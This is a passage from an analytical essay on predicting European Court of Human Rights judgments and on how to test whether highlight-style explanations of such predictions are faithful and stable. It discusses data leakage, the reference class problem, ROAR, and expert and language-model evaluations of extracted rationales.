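- Judges will go on deciding on the same grounds.
- The mix of cases will stay the same.
- The predictor was right on the test cases for the right reasons.

Regular retesting can expose failures of the first two, though only after some parties have received bad predictions. Checking the third requires some knowledge of what the predictor relied on, which is a problem for anyone who wants to drop explanations entirely.

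Performance testing is easier to defend for algorithms that estimate facts a judge would otherwise have to estimate, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A study can compare the algorithm's estimates with those of judges. Prakken (2024) calls these algorithms "algorithmic experts" in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*

Researchers can test whether tools that help people apply the law improve decisions. Prakken cites Tessec, a Dutch program that supported officials deciding on social benefits. Before it was introduced, 34 of 50 cases contained errors, and afterwards 18 of 50 did. This comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as extra training at the same time. But it measures errors in the officials' decisions, whereas the usual accuracy score for a judgment predictor measures only agreement with the court.

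### Explanations for non-predictions

Medvedeva and McBride's review showed that most published accuracy scores do not measure forecasting. In *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, Medvedeva (2025) extends this criticism to explanations. She argues that if a model uses facts that nobody had before the decision, its highlights or reasons are "explanations for non-predictions". Her examples include highlighted sentences in Indian judgments, Ye and colleagues' court views, and Valvoda and Cotterell's study of precedent.

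Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) point out in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* that almost any judge will write the facts with the result in mind. They compare predicting the result from such a text to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal yesterday from a report on the contents of the breakfast plate.

The two pairs of dates in K.I.'s facts section show how this could give away the outcome. They were essential to the judgment, which found his appeals too slow, but the drafter might have left such dates out if speed had not been in dispute. A model could therefore learn to associate paired dates with a breach of Article 5 without calculating the delay. A highlight on those dates would look legally perfect, but it would be no use to a lawyer preparing a new application, who has a box of documents and does not yet know which dates the Court will mention.

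The best-known model for predicting Strasbourg rulings, Aletras and colleagues' 2016 classifier, had this problem. It predicted outcomes from sections of the published judgments, with an average accuracy of 79%. Newspapers reported that a computer could predict verdicts. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might have tailored its wording of the facts to the outcome, but thought that published judgments were similar enough to the parties' filings to test the idea of predicting outcomes from text.

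Scores for real forecasts are much lower, as Medvedeva and colleagues found when they switched to the summaries written before the decision. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the few other datasets suited to forecasting, built from American class actions. Medvedeva and McBride report an accuracy of 67% on it. A model that predicted US Supreme Court decisions using background information, such as the type of case and the lower court it came from, was right about 70% of the time. According to Prakken, none of the 12 forecasting papers in Medvedeva and McBride's review reached 80%.

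The leak may not account for the whole drop in scores in the Strasbourg study. A summary written at an early stage can also contain less information about the case, which would make prediction harder even if the later text did not reveal the outcome. But a lawyer who wants a forecast will have only the earlier documents, so the lower scores are the relevant ones whatever the cause.

Medvedeva is equally critical of systems that generate legal reasoning, because researchers have rarely checked whether the reasons are legally sound. She concedes that the methods for explaining classifiers might eventually work for models that use facts recorded before the judgment, though few people are building such models. Taken alone, the data leak is a reason to get better data rather than to exclude predictors permanently.

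### Why a good forecast may not help a judge

Suppose someone builds an honest forecaster, and it outputs "violation" for K.I. On the test cases, 85% of its "violation" predictions were correct. It is tempting to conclude that a competent judge would have an 85% chance of finding a violation in his case. Bex and Prakken deny this. The 85% is a frequency across a class of cases:

Pr(violation | predicted "violation") = correct "violation" predictions ÷ all "violation" predictions

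It gives the chance for K.I. only if nothing else about his case is relevant, and the judge always knows more about a case than a program's prediction. In Prakken's example, 98% of Italians eat pasta every week and Claudia is Italian, but she is allergic to pasta. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and somebody has to decide which class matters.

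The overall share of correct predictions can hide a large difference between easy and hard cases. Suppose a model predicts a violation in 100 cases, and is right in all 70 clear cases but in only 15 of the 30 hard ones. Overall, 85 predictions are correct, but the predictions are worthless in the hard cases, where a judge might want help. The judge has to study a case to find out whether it is hard, so Bex and Prakken conclude that the judge may as well ignore the prediction.

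A developer could report accuracy for narrower groups of cases, but the groups soon become too small to give reliable figures. The probability that the model outputs for a case does not solve the problem either, because a model can give a high probability to a wrong prediction.

Bex and Prakken's argument refutes the idea that the predicted outcome is the "normal" one, from which a judge should depart only for special reasons. Some people do hold this idea; Prakken quotes a Dutch judge who expected in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain any departure from an algorithm's prediction. But the argument does not quite show that a prediction contains no information. If a predictor were right in 65% of hard cases, an undecided judge could learn something about what colleagues would do. The judge would still need to know how much of the prediction merely repeated what was already in the file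 and, more fundamentally, a guess about colleagues is not a legal ground for a decision.

Some supporters hope that predictors will make judges more consistent. Bex and Prakken argue in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* that forcing every judge to follow the same program would achieve this in the wrong way. The program's accuracy would rise to 100% because judges would be copying it, and any mistakes in its training cases would become established practice. If judges only consulted it, automation bias would still be a danger. Following the program also would not ensure that like cases are treated alike, because a program that works from text can miss a small difference in wording that matters greatly in law.

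Bex and Prakken make one concession to performance testing. Suppose research showed that judges make fewer mistakes when they always follow the predictor than when they examine each case. If courts aimed to minimise errors in the long run, Bex and Prakken see no reason in principle not to rely on it. Banks decide on loans this way because they care about total losses, not about whether they treated one customer fairly. But Bex and Prakken think most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case, so adopting the banks' approach would require a major change in legal thinking.

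The choice may be less stark than they suggest, since every wrong judgment is also an injustice to somebody. A litigant might reasonably prefer a method that errs less often. But nobody has shown that a judgment predictor reduces legal errors, and measuring how often it agrees with past judges could not show this.

Bex and Prakken would still let judges use an explanation that gives legal grounds. Judges would use it as they use a law journal, considering the argument and ignoring the fact that a program predicted the result. A hierarchical BERT with highlights would not qualify, but a factor model could, provided that legal experts had tested the quality of its explanations.

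### When prediction replaces persuasion

Pasquale and Cashwell have a broader worry that would remain even if forecasts became very accurate. They call the use of predictive analytics in the courts a "jurisprudence of behaviorism", after the school of psychology that studied behaviour as responses to stimuli. On this approach, a judge is like a storm cloud whose path a forecaster tries to predict, and the legal argument that leads from the facts to the decision no longer matters.

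They also think that a predictor could be "an engine of influence" on the courts whose decisions it predicts. Lawyers might turn down clients whose cases score low, and a court with a large backlog might deal first with the cases that score well. In K.I.'s case, a lawyer who saw a low probability for Article 5 § 4 might have dropped the complaint about slow appeals. The judges would then never have ruled on the translation agency, and that ruling would have been missing from the next predictor's training data. Such predictions can look accurate partly because they discourage people from bringing the cases that would have proved them wrong.

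Part of Pasquale and Cashwell's critique is dated, because current language models handle meaning far better than the 2016 Strasbourg model, which counted words and short phrases. They criticise that model for ignoring meaning. Its most predictive topic for Article 8, the right to private and family life, included the words "son", "body", "result" and "russian", and they ask whether a court using the model to set priorities would favour sons over daughters, or Russians over Poles. But even a model that interprets a complaint perfectly can deter a lawyer from bringing it, and they say explicitly that better predictions would not answer their objection.

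They propose that anyone who uses such a tool during litigation should disclose it to the judge and the other side, and that all parties should have access to it on equal terms. Otherwise, they expect richer litigants to gain another advantage over poorer ones.

### Uses outside the judge's decision

Bex and Prakken limit their conclusions to judges deciding individual cases, and they accept that a gambler betting on outcomes should take a good predictor into account. An insurer or a company that funds hundreds of lawsuits is in a similar position. It needs the predicted frequencies of outcomes to be right across all its cases and can absorb losses on the unusual ones, so tested error rates may be enough, with a rough explanation or none.

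An individual litigant has only one case and needs to know whether it is unusual. Prakken thinks predictions might help litigants if the area of law has a stable set of relevant features, there is enough data, and the system can discuss the case with them. Even a crude explanation would be useful, because a client who learns that a forecast rests mainly on the type of claim can ask a lawyer what makes their claim different. If the explanation is wrong, the client can still go to court and get a judge's reasons.

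Triage, which means deciding which cases to handle first, is riskier than it looks. Aletras and colleagues suggested that their model could help the Strasbourg court give priority to likely violations. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 applications reveal a violation, roughly the share that reached a judgment in 2020, and that a model is right 79% of the time about both kinds:

| | Flagged as urgent | Not flagged |
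|---|---|---|
| 50 with a violation | about 40 | about 10 |
| 950 without one | about 200 | about 750 |

Only one flag in six would be correct. The court might accept this if staff read every flagged file and the unflagged files waited only a little longer. It would be much harder to accept if the ten missed applicants waited for years, or if staff began to treat unflagged cases as weak. An explanation could help staff correct the order of the queue, but the court would learn more about the missed cases by fully reviewing a random sample of the unflagged files.

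Researchers can also use predictors to study courts. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) applies machine learning to 18,937 French rulings on where children should live, to test whether the individual judge influences the outcome. Such work doesn't need explanations that would satisfy a litigant, because it looks for patterns across thousands of cases rather than deciding any of them.

An alternative to explanations still needs suitable data. Aletras and colleagues took their results as some support for the theory that judges respond more to facts than to legal rules. Pasquale and Cashwell object that the data left out applications the Court had rejected as inadmissible, where legal rules often settle the matter. The judges also wrote the account of the facts, so a close match between facts and outcome could mean that the facts drove the decision or that the decision shaped the account.

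## Do highlighted passages show what the model relied on?

Supporters of highlights want K.I.'s lawyer to be able to challenge the paragraphs behind a bad prediction. Rudin would reply that the highlighted paragraphs may have had little effect on the prediction. Researchers have tried to measure how faithfully highlights show what a model relied on. On Strasbourg cases, most of the highlighting methods they tried barely beat random selection on one common test, and which method is best depends on the test.

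### Putting the scores on a common scale

The sufficiency gap can make a useless explanation look good. Suppose a model gives "violation" a probability of 0.80 on K.I.'s full facts and 0.75 on a blank page, because most of its training cases were violations. A selection that leaves the probability at 0.75 is no more informative than the blank page, but its gap would be only 0.05.

Researchers correct for this by running the model on blank text, in which a neutral token replaces every word, and using the result as a baseline:

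sufficiency(R) = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(R alone))

normalised sufficiency = [sufficiency(R) − sufficiency(blank)] / [1 − sufficiency(blank)]

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without R)) / [1 − sufficiency(blank)]

R is the selected passages, and p is the probability the model gives to the outcome it predicted from the full text. The "max" turns negative differences into zero, so passages count as fully sufficient if the model gives that outcome a higher probability from them alone than from the full text.

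In the earlier example, the probability was 0.80 on the full text and 0.70 on the selection alone. Suppose it is 0.40 on blank text. The selection's sufficiency is then 1 − (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.90, and the blank text's is 1 − (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.60.

normalised sufficiency = (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75

normalised comprehensiveness = 0.20 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50

The full text raises the probability by 0.40 over blank text. The selected passages alone produce three quarters of that rise, and removing them eliminates half of it. Higher is better on both measures.

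These scores depend on the baseline. If the model gave the blank text 0.75 instead of 0.40, the same passages would score −1 and 4, which make no sense as shares. The length of the selection also matters, because a method that selects half of the text has an easier task than one that selects a tenth. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) deals with this by having every method select the same shares of the tokens (2%, 10%, 20% and 50%) and averaging the results.

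### What deletion does to a model

Both measures have a deeper weakness because a text with passages cut out is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the probability falls, the model may have lost important evidence, or it may just handle incomplete text badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They took a program that recognises objects in photographs and replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a uniform colour. The program's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. A new copy of the program, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, got 64% right. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first program failed mainly because it had not been trained on damaged photographs.

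Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, studied the problem in text and think the usual objection is slightly wrong. They argue that, for one particular trained model, the change to the text must have caused any drop, because nothing else changed. They object instead that a model's output on cut-up text depends partly on the random numbers training starts from, since training can't correct the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur in the data. People expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from its cases, so a highlight that depends on those random numbers misleads them.

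Hase and colleagues propose that developers add a copy of each text to the training data, with the same label but at least half of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The method would suit a court well because it makes deletion tests more meaningful for a single case, but the developer has to apply it before anyone uses the model.

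*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a test that leaves every token in place. It randomly blanks out some of the numbers that represent each token, and how many it blanks out depends on the token's importance score. The model still receives unusual input, though probably less unusual than a sentence with tokens removed.

### Removing text and training again

Hooker and colleagues turned their photograph experiment into a general test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Applied to court cases, it would work like this:

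1. Use the explanation method to score every token in the training and test cases.
2. Mask the highest-scoring 10%.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the masked cases and measure its accuracy on the masked test cases.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the results with random masking.

If accuracy falls faster than under random masking, the method has found informative text. The new model was trained on masked cases, so the presence of masks alone should not lower its accuracy.

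Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed the useless features without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features. On real photographs, integrated gradients and the other basic methods did no better than random selection.

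*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, though the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. Its more basic drawback for a court is that it measures a method's average performance over many cases and on newly trained models, so it cannot show whether the highlights in K.I.'s case were accurate for the model that produced them.

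ROAR can also give a faithful method a poor score. Suppose K.I.'s facts mention his fear of torture in two paragraphs and the original model used only one of them. A faithful method would highlight that one. After ROAR removed it, the retrained model could learn from the other paragraph, so its accuracy would stay high and the method would score poorly.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies another distortion: ROAR removes the passages that most favour the predicted outcome and leaves the ones that count against it. A case with a predicted violation would keep its passages favouring the state, while a case with no predicted violation would keep those favouring the applicant. A model retrained on the remaining text can learn this reversed pattern and stay accurate. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring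 features and measure how well a model can learn from those alone. Their fastest version retrains only the final layer, which is about 100 times quicker and leaves most of the original model unchanged.

Even a good ROAR score can be misleading. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, masked half of each bird photograph in a collection. The retrained model was still right 71% of the time when the masked pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% of the time when they formed one random rectangle. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a far better explanation, although neither mask used any information about the model. Blurring the highlights produced by real methods also improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model. The experiments used only images, but long passages might have a similar advantage over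 scattered words.

### Eight methods on Strasbourg cases

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports the fullest test of highlights on court cases. Namazov and colleagues first checked the labels in older ECtHR datasets. The dataset used in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* listed 5,263 cases as non-violations, but only 1,143 were. Most of the others were inadmissible applications. The same kind of labelling error made the word "represented" a confounder. The 2021 dataset of Chalkidis and colleagues was much more accurate, with 1,005 correct labels out of 1,045.

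Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset from the Court's English-language decisions up to December 2025. It has 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, but their experiments used equal numbers of each. They left out any case in which the Court found the same article both breached and respected, which would exclude *K.I. v. Russia* because of its split result on Article 5. They trained a hierarchical version of LEGAL-BERT, a BERT model for legal text, to predict whether the Court found a violation, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77.

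They then tested eight explanation methods against random selection. Six were attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and attention weights. The other two select whole stretches of text:

- **MaRC** (Masked Rationale Creation) gives every token a mask value between 0 and 1 and keeps adjusting the values. It looks for a short selection, in connected stretches, that gives the predicted outcome a high probability by itself and leaves a remainder that gives it a low one.
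- **ISR** (instance-specific rationale extraction) tries several attribution methods and passage lengths on each case. It uses whichever selection changes the model's output most when masked.

The table shows results for six of the methods. The last column is the model's F1 score when it received only the selected passages.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 on selected passages |
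|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Attention scaled by gradients | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Three of the methods a vendor would be likely to offer did poorly on the two faithfulness measures. LIME was slightly better than random selection, while integrated gradients and plain attention weights were about the same as random selection. Namazov and colleagues did not test SHAP or occlusion.

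Masking randomly chosen text removed 45% of the rise in probability that the full text had produced. This may be because the evidence is spread thinly through each case, or because masking damages the model's output regardless of which text is hidden. If masking itself does the damage, it inflates the comprehensiveness score of every method in the table.

MaRC scored far higher than the other methods on both faithfulness measures, but it searches for passages with almost exactly the properties that raise these scores. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers optimized a deletion score and found sequences of deletions that changed the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model normally behaves. MaRC could similarly find an odd combination of fragments that makes the model output "violation", even if the model relied little on those fragments when it processed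 the full text. The methods also selected different amounts of text, which makes the scores harder to compare.

To remove the effect of length, Namazov and colleagues ran ROAR, and the ranking changed. Attention weights ranked first, although they had only matched random selection on normalised sufficiency and scored slightly below it on comprehensiveness. ISR ranked above MaRC.

A likely reason is that ROAR measures something else, because it checks the retrained model's answers against the Court's decisions. The F1 column in the table, where attention also leads, is based on the Court's decisions too. Attention may therefore be good at finding text that reveals what the Court decided, whether or not the original model relied on that text. Namazov and colleagues also masked only the tokens with the highest positive scores, and they acknowledge that leaving in the strongly negative ones may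 have affected the results.

### What a lawyer made of the passages

Namazov and colleagues then had a lawyer assess the selected passages. They chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. Expert A, a lawyer, read the facts and marked the passages that supported a violation. Expert B, another lawyer, received only the passages selected by Expert A, MaRC or ISR, and judged whether together they supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one.

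MaRC's passages failed on both counts in seven of the ten cases and ISR's in nine, mainly because they were hard to understand. Typical selections included "stated that, based" and strings of numbers cut from the middle of a sentence. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about eviction from a Moscow flat, ISR selected 25 fragments, such as "family . 12 . on 15", which Expert B called "just random words".

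Expert A had mostly chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them. These selections totaled 3,959 tokens over the ten cases, fewer than MaRC's 5,183, but Expert B found them far more sufficient.

Ten cases and one evaluator are a small basis for any conclusion, and Namazov and colleagues say the cost of expert time prevented a larger study. But an earlier round had similar results. Several legal experts judged single passages from five cases, deciding each by majority vote, and found that 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome.

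The passages may still be faithful, because a model could really respond to "family . 12 . on 15". If so, the highlight would be valuable evidence that nobody should rely on the model. But the fragment could also be a by-product of the search for high scores, and the available tests cannot show which explanation is correct. In either case, K.I.'s lawyer could not base an argument on the fragment.

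Chalkidis and colleagues built their model to select whole paragraphs as the grounds for its prediction, and a court could require the same. That would make the highlights readable, but it could also make them too convincing. If the model responded only to a date, highlighting the whole paragraph could lead a lawyer to think it had relied on the legal point made there.

### Replacing the expert with a language model

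Expert reviews are expensive, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace Expert B. They gave three open models the same 30 sets of passages and measured the models' agreement with Expert B using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest kappa was 0.40, for Llama 3.1 on whether the passages were sufficient. Because there were so few documents, the plausible range for that figure was 0.05 to 0.71. Across all the models, questions and prompts, only two of the 18 ranges were entirely above zero.

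The models sometimes agreed with each other much more than with the lawyer. When given polished versions of Expert B's earlier comments as examples, Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only about 0.2 with Expert B. A court that used several language models to check one another could therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation.

All three models are from 2023 or 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But thirty documents would be too few to show that a new model can replace a lawyer.

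### Explaining why an applicant lost

People who are likely to lose have the most reason to ask for an explanation, but the models perform worst on those cases. In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) trained LEGAL-BERT to predict one of three outcomes for each article of the Convention: claimed and violated, claimed but not violated, or not claimed. The model's F1 score was 78 out of 100 for violations and 17 for failed claims. It recognised only 87 of the 842 failed claims. For 580 of the others, it predicted that the applicant had not made the claim.

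Staliūnaitė and colleagues explained the predictions with integrated gradients and with contrastive explanations, which show why a model predicted one outcome rather than a chosen alternative. The contrastive method masks a paragraph and measures only the part of the resulting change that affects the choice between those two outcomes. Researchers could use it to look for the facts that made the model predict that a claim would fail rather than succeed.

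Both sets of scores were almost uncorrelated with the paragraphs that the judges had referred to in their rulings, with no correlation stronger than 0.094. This could mean that the model relied on different facts from the judges, or that the methods misidentified what it relied on. The comparison cannot show which, because it tests the highlights against the judges' reasoning instead of the model's.

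One of their cases concerned a father named Eberhard who had struggled to get access to his young daughter. The Court found a breach of his right to family life but not of his right to a fair trial, and the model correctly predicted that the fair trial claim would fail. The contrastive method's top-ranked paragraph described a domestic court dismissing one of his requests because he had not submitted the required documents, which fits the prediction. Its second-ranked paragraph was about the mother's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which seems to help his claim. The top-ranked paragraph under integrated gradients described an order that granted him four hours a week with his daughter and noted that she had been pleased to see him.

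Staliūnaitė and colleagues doubt that such highlights would help a user, because the highlighted passages support opposite outcomes. That is a little harsh, since a close case has facts on both sides and an accurate explanation should include both. But the highlights would have to show which way each paragraph moved the prediction. Otherwise, the father's lawyer could not tell whether the model had counted the mother's refusal in the father's favour.

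In their last experiment, Staliūnaitė and colleagues altered the model itself, using concept erasure. This technique changes a model's internal numbers so that a simple classifier can no longer detect a chosen concept in them, such as whether both sides had an equal chance to present their case. If the predictions get worse, the model probably needed that concept. The researchers erased 27 legal concepts one at a time and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. They conclude that the model's predictions have no reliable basis in legal reasoning.

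The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The largest fall in F1 was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a big drop, and it may have missed statistical significance only because few cases had the necessary annotations. For nearly half of the concepts, the classifier found no true examples in the test cases even before the erasure, so there was little to erase. That failure suggests the model had not learned those concepts clearly, which supports the researchers' conclusion for a different reason. The result applies to BERT-type classifiers and provides little evidence about prompted language models.

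### Choosing a test for a court

A highlight on the paragraph about K.I.'s slow appeals could mean that the prediction depended on that paragraph, or that the paragraph alone was enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues would therefore choose a test based on what the explanation is for.

Under American credit law, for example, a lender that refuses someone a loan must state the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe the factors it scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a form of Shapley value that compares the applicant with someone who would be approved. Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison with someone just above the approval threshold, because the reasons are supposed to show applicants where they fell short. A comparison with an excellent borrower could draw attention to differences that didn't matter.

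Splitting a joint effect between factors can also hide a mistake. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Late payments and recent credit applications independently add 3 and 2.5 points. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A lender's notice with room for two reasons would then list late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

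Changing one factor at a time would reveal that mistake. But it would miss the opposite situation, where either of two facts is enough on its own, as with the two paragraphs about K.I.'s fear of torture.

A court would therefore need different tests for different questions about a judgment predictor:

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Would the prediction change if the file had this fact wrong? | Correct the fact and rerun the model |
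| Are the highlighted passages enough to account for the prediction? | Run the model on those passages alone |
| Did the applicant's nationality affect the prediction? | Change every mention of it together and rerun the model |
| Which highlighting method should the court buy? | Compare the methods with random selection over many cases, with and without retraining |

A litigant contesting a prediction will usually care most about how correcting a fact would change it. Editing a fact and rerunning the model also avoids much of the trouble with deletion, because the edited text can still read like an ordinary case. If the model had highlighted the paragraphs on K.I.'s slow appeals, his lawyer could change the dates so that the Moscow City Court took 4 and 7 days instead of 49 and 79, and run the model again. If the probability of a breach of Article 5 stayed the same, the lawyer would know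 that the delay had not affected the prediction, however sensible the highlight looked.

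## Do explanations stay the same when nothing relevant changes?

If K.I.'s lawyer and Russia's lawyer each asked the same service to explain the same prediction, one might get the paragraphs on K.I.'s slow appeals and the other the paragraph on his refugee claim. They would then prepare to argue about different facts, and an appeal court that reran the tool might get a third set. A party with enough money could keep rerunning it until it produced a convenient explanation.

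An explanation can change when nothing relevant has changed because the explanation method is partly random, a different method is used, the model is retrained, or the text is trivially edited. These causes need separate treatment because some make an explanation wrong and others don't.

### Chance within one method

LIME and SHAP run the model on a random sample of edited versions of a case, so two runs on the same case can give the same paragraph different scores. Suppose the true scores of two paragraphs are 0.10 and 0.09, and each estimate is typically off by 0.02 because of sampling. The method would rank the paragraphs in the wrong order about 36% of the time, and two lawyers who each ran it once would get different orders nearly half the time. With 100 times as many samples, the typical error would shrink to 0.002 and the order would almost never change.

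More computation therefore solves most of this problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, increased the number of samples until the scores stabilized. LIME needed 3,000 samples for records with seven items about a defendant and 500 for short news texts. They could also calculate exact Shapley values for the records, because seven items have only 128 combinations. Doing the same for K.I.'s sixteen paragraphs would be slow but possible.

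Scoring larger units of text, such as sentences, can also make explanations more stable. *More Than Words* (2021) recomputed explanations of text classifiers ten times on the same input, and the scores for sentences often, though not always, varied less than those for single words.

A fix that takes less computation is to set the random seed, the number that determines which samples the program draws. Every run then gives the same result, but that result may be wrong, and whoever picks the seed can try several and keep the result they prefer. Occlusion and integrated gradients avoid the issue because they involve no random sampling.

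### Different methods, different grounds

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on the same predictions. One of their models sorted news texts by topic with 91% accuracy. For each pair of methods, they took each method's eleven highest-scoring words, about a quarter of an average text, and counted how many had the same rank on both lists. For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the words did.

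That measure is very strict. If one method ranks five words A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them E, A, B, C, D, the lists score zero even though they contain the same words. Ignoring the order gives higher scores, but even two closely related methods shared only 61% of their top words.

The methods also disagreed about a model with just seven inputs, which Krishna and colleagues had trained to reproduce COMPAS's high or low risk ratings. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs that ranked high under one method tended to rank low under the other.

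Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into disagreements between explanation methods. In a separate survey, they showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition would be dangerous in court. If one method highlighted "represented" and another highlighted the slow appeals, nearly everyone would choose the appeals and miss the confounder.

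More computation can't settle these disagreements, because the methods measure different things, as occlusion and the Shapley value did for K.I.'s two paragraphs about torture. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) goes further and argues that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output. That may be too strong for a precise question, such as whether correcting one date would change the prediction, but the question of which facts mattered most has several defensible answers.

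### Retraining the model

Training starts from random numbers and usually processes the cases in random order, so a developer who trains the same kind of model twice on the same cases gets two different models. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared models that differed only in their starting numbers. Even when the models made identical predictions, their explanations ranked the words differently by importance.

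Explanations can differ greatly between different kinds of model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain them quite differently even when they made the same prediction for the same patient. The researchers also tested explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher", and fewer than half of those that were true of one credit model were true of another. In Strasbourg cases, Chalkidis and colleagues' models were equally accurate but varied in which paragraphs they selected.

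These explanations may all be faithful. Two models can reach the same prediction from different facts, just as two judges can agree on a result for different reasons. If so, the instability is in the models, and a good explanation method should reveal it. This is still awkward for a court, because it is a matter of chance whether the version it bought relies on K.I.'s refugee claim or his slow appeals.

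*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes a way to measure how much chance in training affects explanations. The researchers trained 200 versions of a model on each dataset, kept those that were about equally accurate, and compared explanations only for texts that all the remaining versions labelled the same way. Their explanation method used no random sampling, so any differences came from the models. A court could ask a vendor for the same test with perhaps ten versions.

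Simpler models can avoid unstable explanations. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), a study of French journalism, found that a model built on measurable features of the text gave identical explanations every time it was trained. This model was slightly less accurate than the language models, but Rudin would probably accept that loss.

### Trivial edits to the text

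To measure stability under trivial edits, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, make small random changes to a case and average how far the scores move:

instability(x) = average over the altered cases x′ of Σ | score of i in x − score of i in x′ |

The sum runs over all the features i. If an edit changed three paragraphs' scores from 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the highest- and lowest-scoring paragraphs would swap places and the distance would be 0.20.

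Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations changed in this way although the model was stable. Such changes count against the explanation method, but if the prediction changes too, the explanation should change with it. In the Swiss experiment of Santosh and colleagues, swapping the lower court's name could flip a prediction, and an explanation that stayed the same would have hidden the name's effect.

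Random changes suit tables of numbers better than court files, because someone has to decide which edits to a court file are legally irrelevant. A year's difference in age would not matter in K.I.'s case, but it could determine whether another defendant should have been tried as a child.

An average over all cases can also hide worse explanations for one group of people. Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods on three datasets and found that such differences were more common with complex models. The differences were clearer in the explanations' accuracy and conciseness than in their stability. The researchers give the example of a hospital where explanations for male patients show that a model relies on irrelevant facts, while those for female patients suggest that it relies on symptoms. Doctors would then distrust the model only when treating men.

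### A penalty that changed the explanations and little else

Explanations can change for many reasons, so a change in their quality may not show whether the model treats people fairly. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested this in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, using the European Court of Human Rights cases in LexGLUE. They trained LegalBERT to predict which of ten articles an applicant had alleged the state violated. About 80% of the training cases were too long for the model, so it received only their first and last 256 tokens.

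They then trained it again with a penalty meant to reduce bias. It comes from a theory in psychology that people stereotype groups along two dimensions, warmth and competence. The penalty uses 38 pairs of opposite words related to these dimensions and pushes the model's numbers for the two words in each pair apart:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × average of max(0, similarity of the pair + 0.5)

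Similarity runs from −1 to 1. A pair with a similarity of 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.8, and the penalty drops to zero once the similarity falls to −0.5. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts, and El Kacemi and colleagues chose the value that gave the best predictions on separate validation cases. This approach is attractive because nobody has to list every group that might suffer from bias.

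A control experiment paired the same words at random, which removes the link to warmth and competence. The table gives averages for each version over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Measure | Without → with the penalty | Without → with shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
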